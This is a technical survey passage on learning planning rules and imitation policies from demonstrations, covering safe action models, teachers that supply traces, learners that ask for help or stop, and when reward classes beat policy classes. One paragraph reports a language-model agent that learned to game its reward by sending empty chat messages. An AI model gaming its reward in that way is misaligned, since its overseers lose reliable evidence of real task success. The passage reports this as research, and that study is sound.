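Counting outcomes isn't enough to estimate the probabilities, because different effects can lead to the same state. For example, an action might paint a block red with probability 0.7 and otherwise do nothing. If the block is already red, the outcome doesn't show which effect occurred. But the probability of any next state is the sum of the probabilities of the effects that lead to it. Each observation is a noisy measurement of such a sum, and the learner knows which effects it includes, so a KWIK version of linear regression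 can recover the individual probabilities. The number of abstentions grows as |A||Ω|³/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors, where |A| is the number of actions and |Ω| the number of possible effects. The designer has to supply the list of possible effects in advance, though not their probabilities.

With that list, Walsh and colleagues prove that STRIPS rules are PAC-MDP-Trace learnable, and that the learner needs at most |A|n traces, where n is the number of candidate facts per action. Each action has its own list of candidates, and a trace that corrects a precondition deletes at least one entry from at least one list. With four actions and nine candidates each, the limit would be 36. This limit covers only traces that correct preconditions. Wrong probabilities can also lead to a poor policy and prompt a trace, but the regression bound limits how often this happens.

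At first, the learner's preconditions may be so strict that no plan in its model reaches the goal. The learner then acts at random for H steps, or ends the episode if it can, so that the teacher sees it perform poorly and supplies a trace.

### Learning when an effect does not occur

Object-oriented MDPs describe objects by attributes such as position, and they have no failure signal. Each action has several possible effects, and the condition that holds in the current state determines which one occurs. Walsh and colleagues give the example of walking right along a corridor that ends at position 5:

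| Condition | Effect on position |
|---|---|
| Clear to the right and good footing | Increases by 2, up to a maximum of 5 |
| Clear to the right, wet floor and freezing | Increases by 1, up to a maximum of 5 |
| Wall to the right | Stays the same |

Suppose the robot goes from position 4 to position 5. Either of the first two effects could have caused this, so it is unclear which condition to update. The third effect did not occur, because the robot moved. Walsh and colleagues solve this problem by learning, for each effect, the conditions under which it does *not* occur.

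An effect fails to occur exactly when the condition for one of the others holds. For the third effect, this means

(clear ∧ good footing) ∨ (clear ∧ wet ∧ freezing),

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". This is not a conjunction, but multiplying it out gives

clear ∧ (good footing ∨ wet) ∧ (good footing ∨ freezing).

If the learner treats each "or" as a single new condition, the rule is a conjunction again, and the learner can find it by deletion. The same method would work for the door in the previous section, which opened when condition 2 or condition 5 held. Ten conditions give 55 candidates (10 single conditions and 45 pairs), one of which is "2 or 5", so the learner would make at most 54 mistakes instead of an unlimited number.

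The method needs the number of possible effects to be small, because the number of new conditions grows exponentially with it. The effects must also be known in advance. In return, the conditions can be of any length, whereas earlier results for learners without a teacher required short conditions. The proof covers only deterministic effects, and Walsh and colleagues left open whether the approach extends to random ones.

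### The experiments of 2010

Walsh and colleagues first tested MBP-Agent on a simulated taxi that had to pick up a passenger on a 5-by-5 grid with walls and deliver them to one of four cells. The learner had to discover how movement works and when it could pick up or drop off the passenger. The teacher supplied a trace after each episode in which the learner's policy was worse than the teacher's. With 4 to 7 traces per trial, MBP-Agent reached optimal behaviour in fewer episodes than DOORMAX, a KWIK-based learner that explored alone. They used only unambiguous effects to make the comparison possible, so this experiment did not test the method for learning when an effect does not occur.

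The next experiment used three blocks and the PutDown rule above. It also included an extra pick-up action and an extra put-down action that did nothing 80% of the time. Walsh and colleagues averaged the results over 30 trials.

| Learner | Result |
|---|---|
| MBP-Agent with an optimal teacher | Learned the preconditions, and to avoid the unreliable actions, from one trace |
| MBP-Agent with a teacher that used the unreliable actions half the time | Took longer to learn the probabilities but eventually acted optimally |
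| KWIK learner alone, with the preconditions given | Performed about as well as the learner with the unreliable teacher |
| KWIK learner alone, with nothing given | Needed far more exploration |

The last three rows suggest that the traces helped mainly by teaching the preconditions, since a learner that already had these could estimate the probabilities without a teacher. The optimal teacher also helped by never using the unreliable actions, so a pessimistic learner had no evidence that they would work. With four blocks, the results were similar, but the learner needed two optimal traces.

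In the third experiment, described in *Efficient Apprenticeship Learning with Smart Humans* (Subramanian and Littman, 2010), a person taught a Lego robot a version of the taxi task. The robot had a gripper, and the "passenger" was a Rubik's Cube. An overhead camera tracked the robot and the cube on a platform 40 inches square. The person gave traces by driving the robot from a laptop. Teaching ended when the robot had completed the task twice on its own from random starting positions.

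The real robot's movements were noisy, so the result for deterministic effects did not apply. Walsh and colleagues instead gave the robot the conditions and had it learn the effects and their probabilities. When they also told it how walls behave, it had 6 conditions to learn about and needed 5 traces and 159 steps. When it had to learn about walls too, it had 60 conditions and needed 10 traces and 516 steps, so ten times as many conditions required only twice as many traces. The experiment shows that the protocol can work with a person and imperfect sensors, but Walsh and colleagues report no variation across repeated runs and no comparison with a robot learning alone. Subramanian and Littman report that the robot learned the task from a single demonstration, but they don't explain why it needed fewer.

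### Plans that never fail

MBP-Agent improves by performing badly and receiving a correction, which is unacceptable if a failed action has serious consequences. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) studies a learner that has only recordings of earlier plans and must produce plans that work the first time.

The SAM learning algorithm (for "safe action model") is pessimistic in the same way as the conjunction learner. Every action starts with all candidate facts and their negations as preconditions, and no effects. For each recorded step, the algorithm deletes any precondition that was false before the action and adds an effect for any fact that became true. It needs no list of possible effects, because nothing is random and every observed change must be an effect.

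The resulting model is *safe*, meaning that whenever it permits an action, the action is possible and has exactly the predicted result. The algorithm can miss an effect only if the fact that the effect makes true was already true every time the action occurred. That fact is then still on the list of preconditions, so the model permits the action only where the missing effect would change nothing. The drawback of safety is that the model may permit no plan for a solvable problem. Juba and colleagues prove that no other safe model consistent with the same recordings permits more.

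They also bound the number of recordings. Let N be the number of ways to apply the relations to the parameters of the actions. If the learner has at least

(2N ln 3 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

recordings, then with probability at least 1 − δ its model fails to solve at most a fraction ε of new problems from the same distribution. Juba and colleagues' example has trucks that move between locations and load and unload packages. With two relations and three actions, N is 6, and 324 recordings are enough for ε = δ = 0.05. (The rules in the example also use the locations of packages. Counting this as a separate relation raises N to 8 and the number of recordings to 412.)

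The bound does not depend on the number of trucks, packages or locations. This was the main advance over Stern and Juba's *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (2017), which learned grounded rules. Grounded rules refer to specific objects, so a model learned for eight blocks has no rules for a ninth.

In tests on 12 domains from planning competitions, SAM learning recovered the true rules from one recording in 11 domains and from two in the other. The bound is therefore very pessimistic for these domains, although the conditions were ideal, since the recordings contained no errors and came from a planner that knew the true rules. As with the conjunction learner, a single faulty sensor reading can cause a lasting error, which here makes the model unsafe.

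### Effects that depend on the situation

In ordinary STRIPS, a successful action has the same effects in every situation, but many real actions have *conditional effects*. For example, a medicine may cure flu in everyone but also cause an allergic reaction in people with a rare blood type. Mordoch, Scala and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects*, extended SAM learning to such actions and found that safety becomes much harder to guarantee.

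The number of recordings in their bound grows exponentially with n, the largest number of facts that an effect can depend on. For a small problem with ten facts, three actions and ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is about 46,000 recordings for n = 1, 615,000 for n = 2 and 5 million for n = 3. Mordoch and colleagues prove that no safe learner can avoid this kind of growth. A harmful side effect could depend on any combination of n facts that the recordings don't contain, so a safe learner has to forbid the action whenever such a combination occurs.

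*Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) gives up safety to learn such rules from much less data. Its learner, OHCAM, has no teacher and instead chooses actions for which the likely rules predict different outcomes. It gives each candidate rule a score that falls with every extra condition and every wrong prediction. On the real robot, each of these made a rule ten times less probable. Because a wrong prediction lowers a rule's score without eliminating the rule, the learner can recover from sensor errors. It starts with simple rules and adds conditions only if the data justify them.

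After 100 actions in each of six simulated domains, OHCAM's rules solved at least 96% of the test problems in five domains and 70% in the sixth. Mordoch and colleagues' method, given 100 actions from an expert planner, solved from 0% to 100% of them, depending on the domain, because in the larger domains it had too little data to allow the actions it needed. Jewett and colleagues also tested OHCAM on a robot arm with about 5% noise. After 250 actions, it solved all 15 test tasks, which involved magnetic blocks that stick together and plates that a dirty sponge makes dirtier.

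These results do not show that demonstrations are unnecessary. Conditional effects in the six simulated domains depend on at most three facts, so a learner can find the conditions by trial and error without demonstrations. A lock with ten tumblers would still be hard to learn this way. The learner also has to be free to make mistakes while it explores.

### Recordings with missing information

The methods so far require recordings that show which objects each action involves, but real recordings often leave this out. In a sliding-tile puzzle, a log might contain only "up", "down", "left" and "right", whereas a STRIPS rule must specify the tile that moves, its old cell and its new cell. *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (Jansen, Gösgens and Geffner, 2025) presents SYNTH, an algorithm that recovers the missing objects by searching for descriptions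 that fit exactly one object every time the action occurs. In the puzzle, these descriptions first identify the blank cell, then the cell next to it in the relevant direction, then the tile in that cell. The recorded actions included only half of the objects on average, yet the learned rules agreed with the true ones in every test.

In *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information About Actions and States*, Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026) also removed the states. Suppose the delivery robot's log contains only entries such as "move to cell 7", "pick up parcel 3" and "drop". Their algorithm SIFT+ proposes hidden relations and checks them against the log. One candidate is a relation that becomes true of a cell when the robot moves there and false when the robot next moves. If this relation is consistent with the whole log, the algorithm can use it as the robot's location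 and work out where the robot picked up parcel 3. The check relies on the assumption that no action adds a fact that is already true, which rules out any relation that would have to become true twice in a row. A related algorithm, SYNTH+, handles cases where the learner can observe some of the relations.

The learned rules again classified every test sequence correctly, but these methods need far more than a few demonstrations. Gösgens and colleagues sampled about 1,000 to 61,000 transitions per domain by searching through the possible states, and learning took about 31 hours in the slowest case. A teacher who always solves the task efficiently would not produce such varied data.

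The table compares the assumptions and guarantees of these methods. All except OHCAM assume that there is no noise.

| Method | What the learner observes | Other main assumptions | What its designers proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM learning (Juba and colleagues) | Complete states and actions | Each parameter of an action stands for a different object | Every plan works, and the number of recordings needed does not depend on the number of objects |
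| Conditional-SAM (Mordoch and colleagues) | Complete states and actions | A known limit on the length of conditions, and only one condition for each result of an action | Every plan works, but the number of recordings grows exponentially with the limit |
| SYNTH (Jansen and colleagues) | States, and actions with some objects missing | The learner can identify the missing objects one at a time | Some finite set of recordings is enough to learn equivalent rules, with no bound on its size |
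| SIFT+ (Gösgens and colleagues) | Actions with some objects missing, and no states | No circular dependencies among the hidden relations, and a way back to the starting state from every state | The same as for SYNTH |
| OHCAM (Jewett and colleagues) | Noisy states after actions it chooses | Any other object that an action affects is related to the objects it names | The search finds the highest-scoring rule for the data, which may still be wrong |

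### Rules from images and language models

All these methods start from symbolic data, but a camera supplies only pixels. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (2026) learns lifted rules from sequences of images, without a record of the actions. *STRIPS-WM* (2026) also learns STRIPS-style rules from images, but its rules are grounded, so they do not carry over to new objects.

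*PDDL-ART* (2026) uses vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to write lifted rules from a single expert demonstration. The system also receives a description of the task, a list of the relevant objects and the names of the available actions. One model writes the rules in PDDL, a standard planning language. Once the rules yield a valid plan, another model checks them against the demonstration, and the first model corrects any errors.

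A successful demonstration can show that a precondition is too strict, because the demonstrator performed the action without meeting it, but it cannot show that a precondition is missing. Juba and colleagues point out that rules with the correct effects and no preconditions are consistent with every recording. SAM learning avoids this problem by keeping every precondition that the data have not ruled out. A vision-language model has to rely on prior knowledge about objects, and checking its rules against the demonstration does not ensure that this knowledge is correct.

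## Who should decide when another demonstration is needed?

In the 2010 protocol, the teacher watches every episode and supplies a trace whenever the learner has done clearly worse. The teacher spends time both watching and demonstrating, and some of the traces show things the learner could have discovered alone. In later work, the teacher can act on a forecast from the learner, the learner can ask for help before it acts, or the learner can stop once it can no longer tell from its recordings what to do.

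### A teacher who waits for a low forecast

MBP-Agent may wait for traces from the teacher to learn slip probabilities that the robot could measure by driving around. *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* (Walsh et al., 2011) changes the learner so that the teacher demonstrates only what the learner cannot efficiently find out alone.

Their KWIK-MBP-Agent uses prediction algorithms that may abstain and make mistakes, each at most a polynomial number of times. When an algorithm abstains, the planner assumes the highest possible reward, which leads the robot to explore what the algorithm cannot yet predict. Otherwise the planner uses the prediction, even if it is pessimistic. A designer can therefore use a KWIK algorithm to learn the slip probabilities and a mistake-bound one to learn the door's conditions. The robot then explores the corridors by itself and needs a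 trace only for the lock.

Success is also measured differently, by a *teacher-interaction bound*. This limits the number of traces, provided that the learner takes only polynomially many steps between traces while its policy is more than ε worse than the teacher's. The bound is never larger than the PAC-MDP-Trace bound for the same learner. It treats the teacher's time as far more important than the learner's failed attempts, which is reasonable if failure only leaves a robot stuck, but not if the robot could fall down the stairs.

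A teacher who sees only the learner's performance would still demonstrate too often. Suppose a door opens when at least one of several unknown conditions holds. With 12 candidate conditions, a known algorithm learns the rule with at most four mistakes and six abstentions. It predicts "open" by default and learns only from failures, so the robot can learn the rule by trying the door. An operator who sees the robot fail would supply a trace of the door opening. The robot would learn nothing from that trace because it agrees with what the robot already predicts.

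The learner therefore reports U_A, the value its model predicts for its own policy, before each episode. The teacher supplies a trace only if

U_A < V_T − (k − 1)ε/k,

where V_T is the true value of the teacher's policy and k is a constant of at least 2. The prediction algorithms must be accurate enough that errors in the parts of the model they have learned change a policy's value by at most ε/k.

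Suppose k is 2, ε is 4 and the operator's route is worth 30. The operator then demonstrates if the forecast is below 28. A forecast of 21 means the model undervalues the operator's route, as in the explain case of the 2010 proof, so a trace will probably reveal an error. If the robot forecasts 45 but its policy is really worth 10, the operator does nothing, because the robot's own run will probably reveal the error.

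The operator sometimes demonstrates to a learner that is already good enough. If the forecast is 27 and the policy is actually worth 29, the operator still provides a trace, because they cannot tell from the forecast alone that the robot is doing well. The trace is still useful because the model's estimate of the value of the operator's route is at least 3 too low.

Every trace thus follows from a *pessimistic mistake*, an error that makes the model undervalue some policy by more than ε/k. Abstentions never have this effect, because the planner fills them in with the best possible outcome. Walsh and colleagues prove that the number of traces is polynomial in the number of pessimistic mistakes, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). The learner's other errors lead to more exploration but don't require more traces from the teacher.

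This division of labour relies heavily on realizability. The conjunction learner that faced the rule "2 or 5" ended up always predicting "open", so its forecast stays high however often it fails, and under the 2011 protocol the operator never steps in. Under the 2010 protocol, the operator would at least keep noticing the failures.

### The experiments of 2011

The first test repeated the Blocks World task from 2010, with the teacher that used unreliable actions half the time. This time the KWIK learner also had a teacher, but the learner always forecast a high value, so it never received a trace and again explored for a very long time. MBP-Agent learned the preconditions from its first trace but kept receiving traces for several more episodes while it learned the probabilities. KWIK-MBP-Agent normally received one trace and then learned the probabilities alone. It was faster than MBP-Agent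 because it tried the actions it knew least about, while the teacher's traces often repeated what was already known. In two of the 30 trials, unlucky samples made its forecast too low and the teacher stepped in again.

The second test was a variant of Wumpus World, a standard game for testing AI programs. The learner moves along five locations, where it can shoot arrows at a randomly moving monster or pick berries. It loses 5 points for each step the monster is alive and gains 2 for each berry. The chance of a hit depends on where the learner and the monster are, so the learner would take too long to find the best shots without a teacher. The teacher hunted optimally but ignored the berries.

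MBP-Agent soon hunted well but rarely discovered that berries had value. KWIK-MBP-Agent explored the rewards first and found the berries, but its forecast fell sharply because its model contained no way to kill the monster. The teacher then supplied traces, mostly between episodes 2 and 10. The learner came to hunt as the teacher did and also pick berries, so it outperformed its teacher. This result depended on the designers' good decision to use a KWIK algorithm for the rewards and a pessimistic one for the dynamics. They also told the learner which variables influence which.

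Without the forecast, a teacher can watch several episodes and estimate how good the learner is. Walsh and colleagues show that a polynomial number of episodes is enough, but that number can be large. The teacher has to wait until the learner has explored what it can, then average over enough episodes to measure its policy. If the total reward of an episode can vary over a range of 50, then under a standard bound the teacher needs about 4,600 episodes to estimate the average to within 1 with 95% confidence. With the forecast, the teacher needs only one number per episode instead of this observation.

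### A learner that asks before it acts

The 2011 learner improves by failing and starting again. A company with one car cannot train a driver this way if the first serious failure destroys the car. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) studies imitation in an environment that never resets. At each step, the learner either acts or lets the demonstrator act instead. It sees no rewards and aims only to act as the demonstrator would.

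The learner starts with a finite or countably infinite class of candidate policies, each with a positive prior weight. For example, the class could contain every program that computes a policy in linear time, with shorter programs weighted more heavily. The candidates may choose actions randomly and may depend on everything that has happened so far. After each step the demonstrator takes, the learner does an ordinary Bayesian update, multiplying each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave to the demonstrator's action and then rescaling the weights to add up to 1.

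The learner turns the weights into actions in an unusual way. It ranks the candidates by weight and keeps those whose weight is at least α times the total weight of all candidates ranked at least as high. For example, if α is 0.1 and four candidates have weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.06 and 0.04, the learner keeps only the top two, because 0.06 is less than a tenth of 0.96, the sum of the top three weights. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining candidate gives it, and asks the demonstrator with the leftover probability.

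The table applies this rule to a robot at a junction where south leads to a stairwell.

| | North | East | South | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A (weight 0.6) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – |
| Candidate B (weight 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | – |
| Learner | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |

Suppose A is the operator's true policy. A learner that averaged the two candidates by weight would drive into the stairwell on one visit in thirty, although the operator never does. The cautious learner never drives into it. More generally, as long as the true policy is among the candidates it keeps, the learner never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. If the steps it hands over are also counted, each action's total probability is at most 1 + θ times its probability under the demonstrator, where θ is the probability of asking. Here θ is 0.2, and the robot goes east with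 a total probability of 0.36 instead of 0.3.

The demonstrator's policy stays among the candidates forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. The designer should therefore set α far below w, but has to guess w because they don't know the demonstrator's policy.

### How often it asks, and what it prevents

Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities over the learner's whole life is finite:

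E[θ₁³ + θ₂³ + …] ≤ s, where s = |A|(24/w + 12)/α³

and |A| is the number of actions. The learner may go on asking forever, but ever more rarely. Over T steps, the bound implies an expected total of at most s^(1/3) T^(2/3) questions.

The constant s is very large. Suppose the robot has four actions and 1,000 equally weighted candidates, and the designer accepts a 1% chance of ever discarding the true one. Then α is 0.00001 and s is about 10²⁰. A learner that asks at every step asks T questions, so the bound improves on this only once T exceeds s.

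In a small simulation, the learner did far better than this. A travel agent chose four features of a restaurant for each of three clients, such as whether it should have a Michelin star, and picked each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This gives 531,441 candidate policies. A client quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching the agent's pattern. Over 20 simulations of 32,768 steps each, the learner asked the agent about 487 times per simulation on average, and no client quit. Somebody needed a restaurant on about 12,300 of the steps per simulation, so the agent handled roughly 4% of the recommendations. The simulation supports the method under ideal conditions, where the candidates included the agent's exact policy.

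The main safety result concerns events that the demonstrator would be unlikely to cause. Let p be the probability of some bad event within t steps if the demonstrator acts throughout. Let q be the probability that the event happens under the learner while the true policy remains among the candidates it keeps. If the environment and the demonstrator react in the same way whoever chose an action, then

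p ≥ q · exp(−(t²s/q)^(1/3)).

As p shrinks, this inequality forces q to shrink too, but only about as fast as 1/(log(1/p))³. If p is zero, q is zero. Unlike earlier guarantees for imitation, the result needs no limit on how bad the event could be. But the bound is very weak for events that are merely unlikely. It rules out q = 1 only if p is below exp(−(t²s)^(1/3)), which is about exp(−460 million) for the robot's first 1,000 steps. In practice, the theorem protects against things the demonstrator would never do, but it doesn't establish how well the learner avoids things the demonstrator does very rarely. Cohen and colleagues do not know whether better bounds are possible.

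The guarantee also requires the class to contain the demonstrator's exact policy, which they admit is often unrealistic for a computer model of a person. A very rich class is more likely to contain it, but the weights then become impractical to compute. Two of the same researchers returned to the method in Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, which calls it intractable and leaves open how to approximate it. An ensemble of trained models might stand in for the candidates, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble might omit a policy that matters.

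That paper does provide evidence that the problem with averaging is real. A language model that imitates people gives some probability to things they would almost never write. The researchers trained an agent to play a teacher in a chat, rewarded it for positive replies from a simulated student, and limited its total departure from the language model. The agent learned to send empty messages, which the student answered with empty replies that earned a neutral score. Switching to silence used most of the departure it was allowed, but after that the language model itself made further silence likely. The experiment did not test the cautious learner, because nobody had a practical version of it.

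### Asking without a list of candidates

Asking for help doesn't guarantee safety by itself. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that in general a learner either keeps asking at a constant rate or, in the worst case, is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This holds even when the demonstrator (the "mentor" in their paper) could avoid catastrophe with certainty.

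They avoid this result by making two assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, for example one with a finite mistake bound. The second is that the distance between situations can be measured so that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The learner then asks the mentor when a situation is too far from those it has asked about. As the number of steps grows, both the total extra risk of catastrophe and the rate of asking approach zero, and the learner never has to compute Bayesian weights.

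*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends this approach from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Its bound on the average loss per step shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. With ten dimensions, making this bound ten times smaller takes 10²² times as many steps. The learner doesn't need an unmanageably long list of candidates, but it does need a description of its situation that uses few dimensions.

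Practical systems use rougher signals. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), the robot-learning method ThriftyDAgger requests help in novel states, where an ensemble of policies disagrees, and in risky states, where it estimates a low chance of finishing the task. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) found in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* that a fixed threshold on disagreement can miss states where the learner needs help and trigger requests where it doesn't. In a driving simulator, the threshold triggered no request when the car in front swerved, but later triggered one on a curve the learner could already handle.

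This method instead trains a function to predict when a person would step in. The function learns to output +1 when the learner's action differs clearly from the person's and −1 for the person's own action, so the learner requests help less often as its actions come to match the person's. The method improved on ThriftyDAgger by 40% in learning efficiency and in how much the person had to take over. But the function needs examples of a person stepping in, so someone still has to watch the first runs from start to finish.

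### A learner that stops when its recordings run out

A learner may have no one to ask while it gathers experience, and may have only recordings from a place that differs from where it will work. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study this case in *Learning When to Stop*. Suppose the operator records trips on a dry floor, and the company then waxes it, so the robot sometimes slides sideways. A ceiling camera films the operator driving on the waxed floor but does not capture the joystick. The learner therefore has states and actions from the training environment, but only states from the test environment.

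The learner must produce a policy and a rule for when to stop. The rule has to be *sound*, meaning that on the waxed floor the robot does about as well as the operator until it stops. Because a robot that never moves would also be sound, though useless, the rule has to be *complete* as well, meaning that the robot rarely stops on the dry floor.

The algorithm, SeqRejectron, is first set up for an operator whose policy is deterministic and belongs to a finite class Π. It keeps every policy in the class that matches all the recorded actions, picks one of them to drive the robot, and uses several others as *validators*. The robot drives until some validator would choose a different action, then stops. For instance, two policies may agree everywhere the operator went on the dry floor but disagree beside the stairwell, a difference that shows up only when the robot slides there.

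Using every matching policy as a validator would be most cautious, but the robot might then stop constantly. SeqRejectron uses the films to choose only a few validators. It aims to choose them so that, on most filmed trips, they disagree with the driving policy no later than any given rival would. Since the operator's true policy is one of the rivals, the robot will then usually stop before it departs from what the operator would do.

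A symmetry argument shows why a few validators are enough. If ten validators and one rival are drawn independently from the same distribution over policies, all eleven are equally likely to be the first to disagree with the driving policy, so the rival is strictly first with probability at most 1/11. The minimax theorem for two-player games then gives a single way of drawing validators for which the same bound holds against every rival. The number of validators needed depends only on how often the robot is allowed to stop too late, not on the size of the class or the length of a run.

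Completeness holds because a validator that often disagreed with the driving policy on the dry floor would probably have disagreed with it on a recorded trip, and the algorithm would then have discarded at least one of them. With n recordings from each environment, the stopping rate in training and the loss before stopping in the test environment both shrink roughly as √(log|Π|/n), where the loss is measured as a fraction of the largest possible loss in a run. This rate is the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

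The constants are again large. Even if the class of 256 policies with one direction per quadrant contained the operator's policy, the stated bound would require about 840,000 recordings of each kind to get both quantities below 10% with 95% confidence.

When policies choose actions at random, two of them can differ slightly at every step, so a single disagreement is too crude a signal. For such policies, SeqRejectron measures the difference between two policies' action probabilities, a and b, by the squared Hellinger distance, 1 − Σ√(ab). It adds up these distances over the steps and stops when the total for any validator exceeds a budget. If one policy goes north or east with equal probability and another with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, each step adds about 0.005, so a budget of 0.1 lasts for 19 steps. With random policies, halving the error can take 16 times as many recordings with actions.

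### When no candidate matches the demonstrator

If the class does not contain the demonstrator's policy, discarding every policy that fails to match the recordings may leave nothing useful. Goel and colleagues instead penalize policies for disagreeing with the recordings. For each policy in the class, they take the probability that it departs from the demonstrator at any point in a run, in whichever environment this is more likely. Δ is the smallest such probability in the class. The stopping rate and the loss contain a term that grows with √Δ, and more recordings do not remove it.

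Even a small Δ weakens the guarantee considerably. With Δ = 1%, seven validators and unlimited recordings, the guarantee is only that the robot stops on at most 61% of training runs and, in the test environment, incurs at most 58% of the largest possible cost before stopping. Δ also covers a whole run, so small chances of error at each step add up. A policy with an independent 1% chance of departing from the operator at each of 40 steps will depart on 33% of runs, and neither bound then rules anything out.

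The experiments used approximate versions of the algorithm and only 30 recordings with actions per task. When the learner stopped, the demonstrator took over for the rest of the run. The table shows how much of the gap between the cloned policy and the demonstrator these takeovers closed in the test environment, averaged over eight repetitions.

| Task | Change in the test environment | Gap closed | Training runs with a stop |
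|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% more mass | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walker | Motor torque cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

These results support stopping on disagreement more than they support choosing validators carefully. Randomly chosen validators did much worse in the pendulum task but about as well as carefully chosen ones in the other four. For the walker, training the validators to disagree with the driving policy on the test recordings mattered more. Without this training, the method closed only 16% of the gap.

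The method also fails if the change hurts performance without leading to unfamiliar states. After a single shove at the start of a run, the walker's later states resembled those in training, so the validators did not disagree and the method closed none of the gap.

### What each arrangement costs the demonstrator

| Arrangement | Work in advance | Work while the learner acts | What can still go wrong |
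|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher reads a forecast (KWIK-MBP) | Work out the value of the teacher's own policy | Read one number per episode and sometimes demonstrate a whole run | The learner does damage while exploring |
| The learner asks (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda) | None | Be available at every step to choose single actions | Questions may stay frequent for a very long time |
| The learner stops (SeqRejectron) | Perform the task in both environments | Take over for the rest of a run, if possible | The learner may stop on nearly every run in the new environment |

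The number of demonstrations doesn't measure how much attention a teacher has to give. In *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016) object that earlier rules for when a teacher should give advice assume constant monitoring, which tires people. The forecast removes most of this burden. A learner that asks questions removes the need to watch but can interrupt at any moment, and twenty questions spread over a day may be more disruptive than forty in a row. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda mention an experimental method in which the learner, once it starts asking, continues until its estimated error is well below the level that triggered the first question. The learner then asks more questions in total but interrupts less often.

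SeqRejectron moves much of the work to before deployment. Its recordings from the test environment are easy to get if people already do the task there on camera, as with public dashcam footage of a new city. Otherwise, the demonstrator has to go there and perform the task many times.

For the delivery robot, the forecast works best on most of the floor, where a failed trip wastes a few minutes and the reward is easy to score. Near the stairwell, the robot should ask for a trace before it moves, because a trace given after it falls can't prevent the fall.

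## Should the learner model how the demonstrator behaves or what makes an answer good?

SeqRejectron and the cautious learner of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda both search among candidate policies. If the demonstrator's policy is not among the candidates, the learners' guarantees weaken or disappear. A learner can instead search among candidate rewards and assume nothing about the demonstrator's habits. The difference matters most when a task has many equally good solutions, and it is easiest to see in single-step tasks.

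### Questions with many correct answers

Joshi and colleagues study a contextual bandit, a one-step task in which a learner receives a question x and gives one answer y. The answer earns a reward r(x, y) between 0 and 1, which the learner never sees. The learner trains on m questions, each paired with one answer from the demonstrator, and its average reward should be at most ε below the demonstrator's. A maths problem, for example, may have millions of written solutions that deserve full marks, and the learner has to produce only one.

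The designer can assume either that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known set Π (the *demonstrator-class assumption*) or that the reward belongs to a known set 𝓡 (the *reward-class assumption*).

If the demonstrator is optimal, a small policy class Π always yields a reward class that is at least as small. For each policy in Π, define a reward of 1 for every answer that policy might give and 0 for every other answer. One of these rewards comes from the demonstrator's own policy. If the learner's answers earn 1 under that reward at least 95% of the time, then at least 95% of them are also among the best under the real reward, whatever it is, because an optimal demonstrator gives only the best answers.

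Conversely, a single reward can yield a huge policy class. Suppose ten questions have three correct answers each, and for each question the demonstrator picks evenly from one, two or all three. There are seven possible selections per question, so 7¹⁰ (about 282 million) policies fit this reward. If the probabilities can be uneven, the number is infinite. In the extreme case where every answer to every question is correct, a learner that knows this needs no demonstrations to earn the full reward, but it still cannot predict which answers the demonstrator would choose for new questions.

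The reward class is therefore the weaker assumption when the demonstrator is optimal. If the demonstrator makes mistakes, the first construction fails because it counts them as correct answers. The designer then has to judge whether it is easier to describe how a particular group of students writes solutions or what makes a solution correct.

### How maximum likelihood fails

Behaviour cloning usually picks the policy under which the recorded answers are most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. It works well if Π is small and contains the demonstrator's policy. If the demonstrator is also optimal, the learned policy's loss is at most 6 ln(2|Π|/δ)/m with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 candidate policies and ε = δ = 0.05, 1,272 demonstrations are enough.

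A small reward class offers no such protection. Suppose the delivery robot handles 10,000 equally common kinds of parcel and must put each parcel either in a locker or on an open tray. The designer considers two rewards, one under which only the locker is acceptable and one under which both places are. The first is correct, and the operator uses the locker for all 100 recorded parcels.

The natural policy class here contains every policy that is optimal under either reward. One policy in this class uses the locker for the recorded kinds of parcel and the tray for all the others. It gives the recorded choices a probability of 1, so no policy has a higher likelihood, but it chooses correctly for at most 1% of the kinds.

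A policy that always uses the locker has the same likelihood, so a better way of breaking ties would solve this problem. Another example from Joshi and colleagues has no ties. It uses a smaller class with one policy per reward, and each policy picks uniformly at random among the answers its reward accepts. Suppose a question has 100 correct answers under reward A and 101 under reward B, with one in common. B is the true reward, and the demonstrator always gives the common answer. Policy A gives this answer with probability 1/100 and policy B with probability 1/101, so maximum likelihood selects A and is right only 1% of the time. More data strengthen the preference for A, and after 1,000 demonstrations policy A's likelihood is about 21,000 times policy B's.

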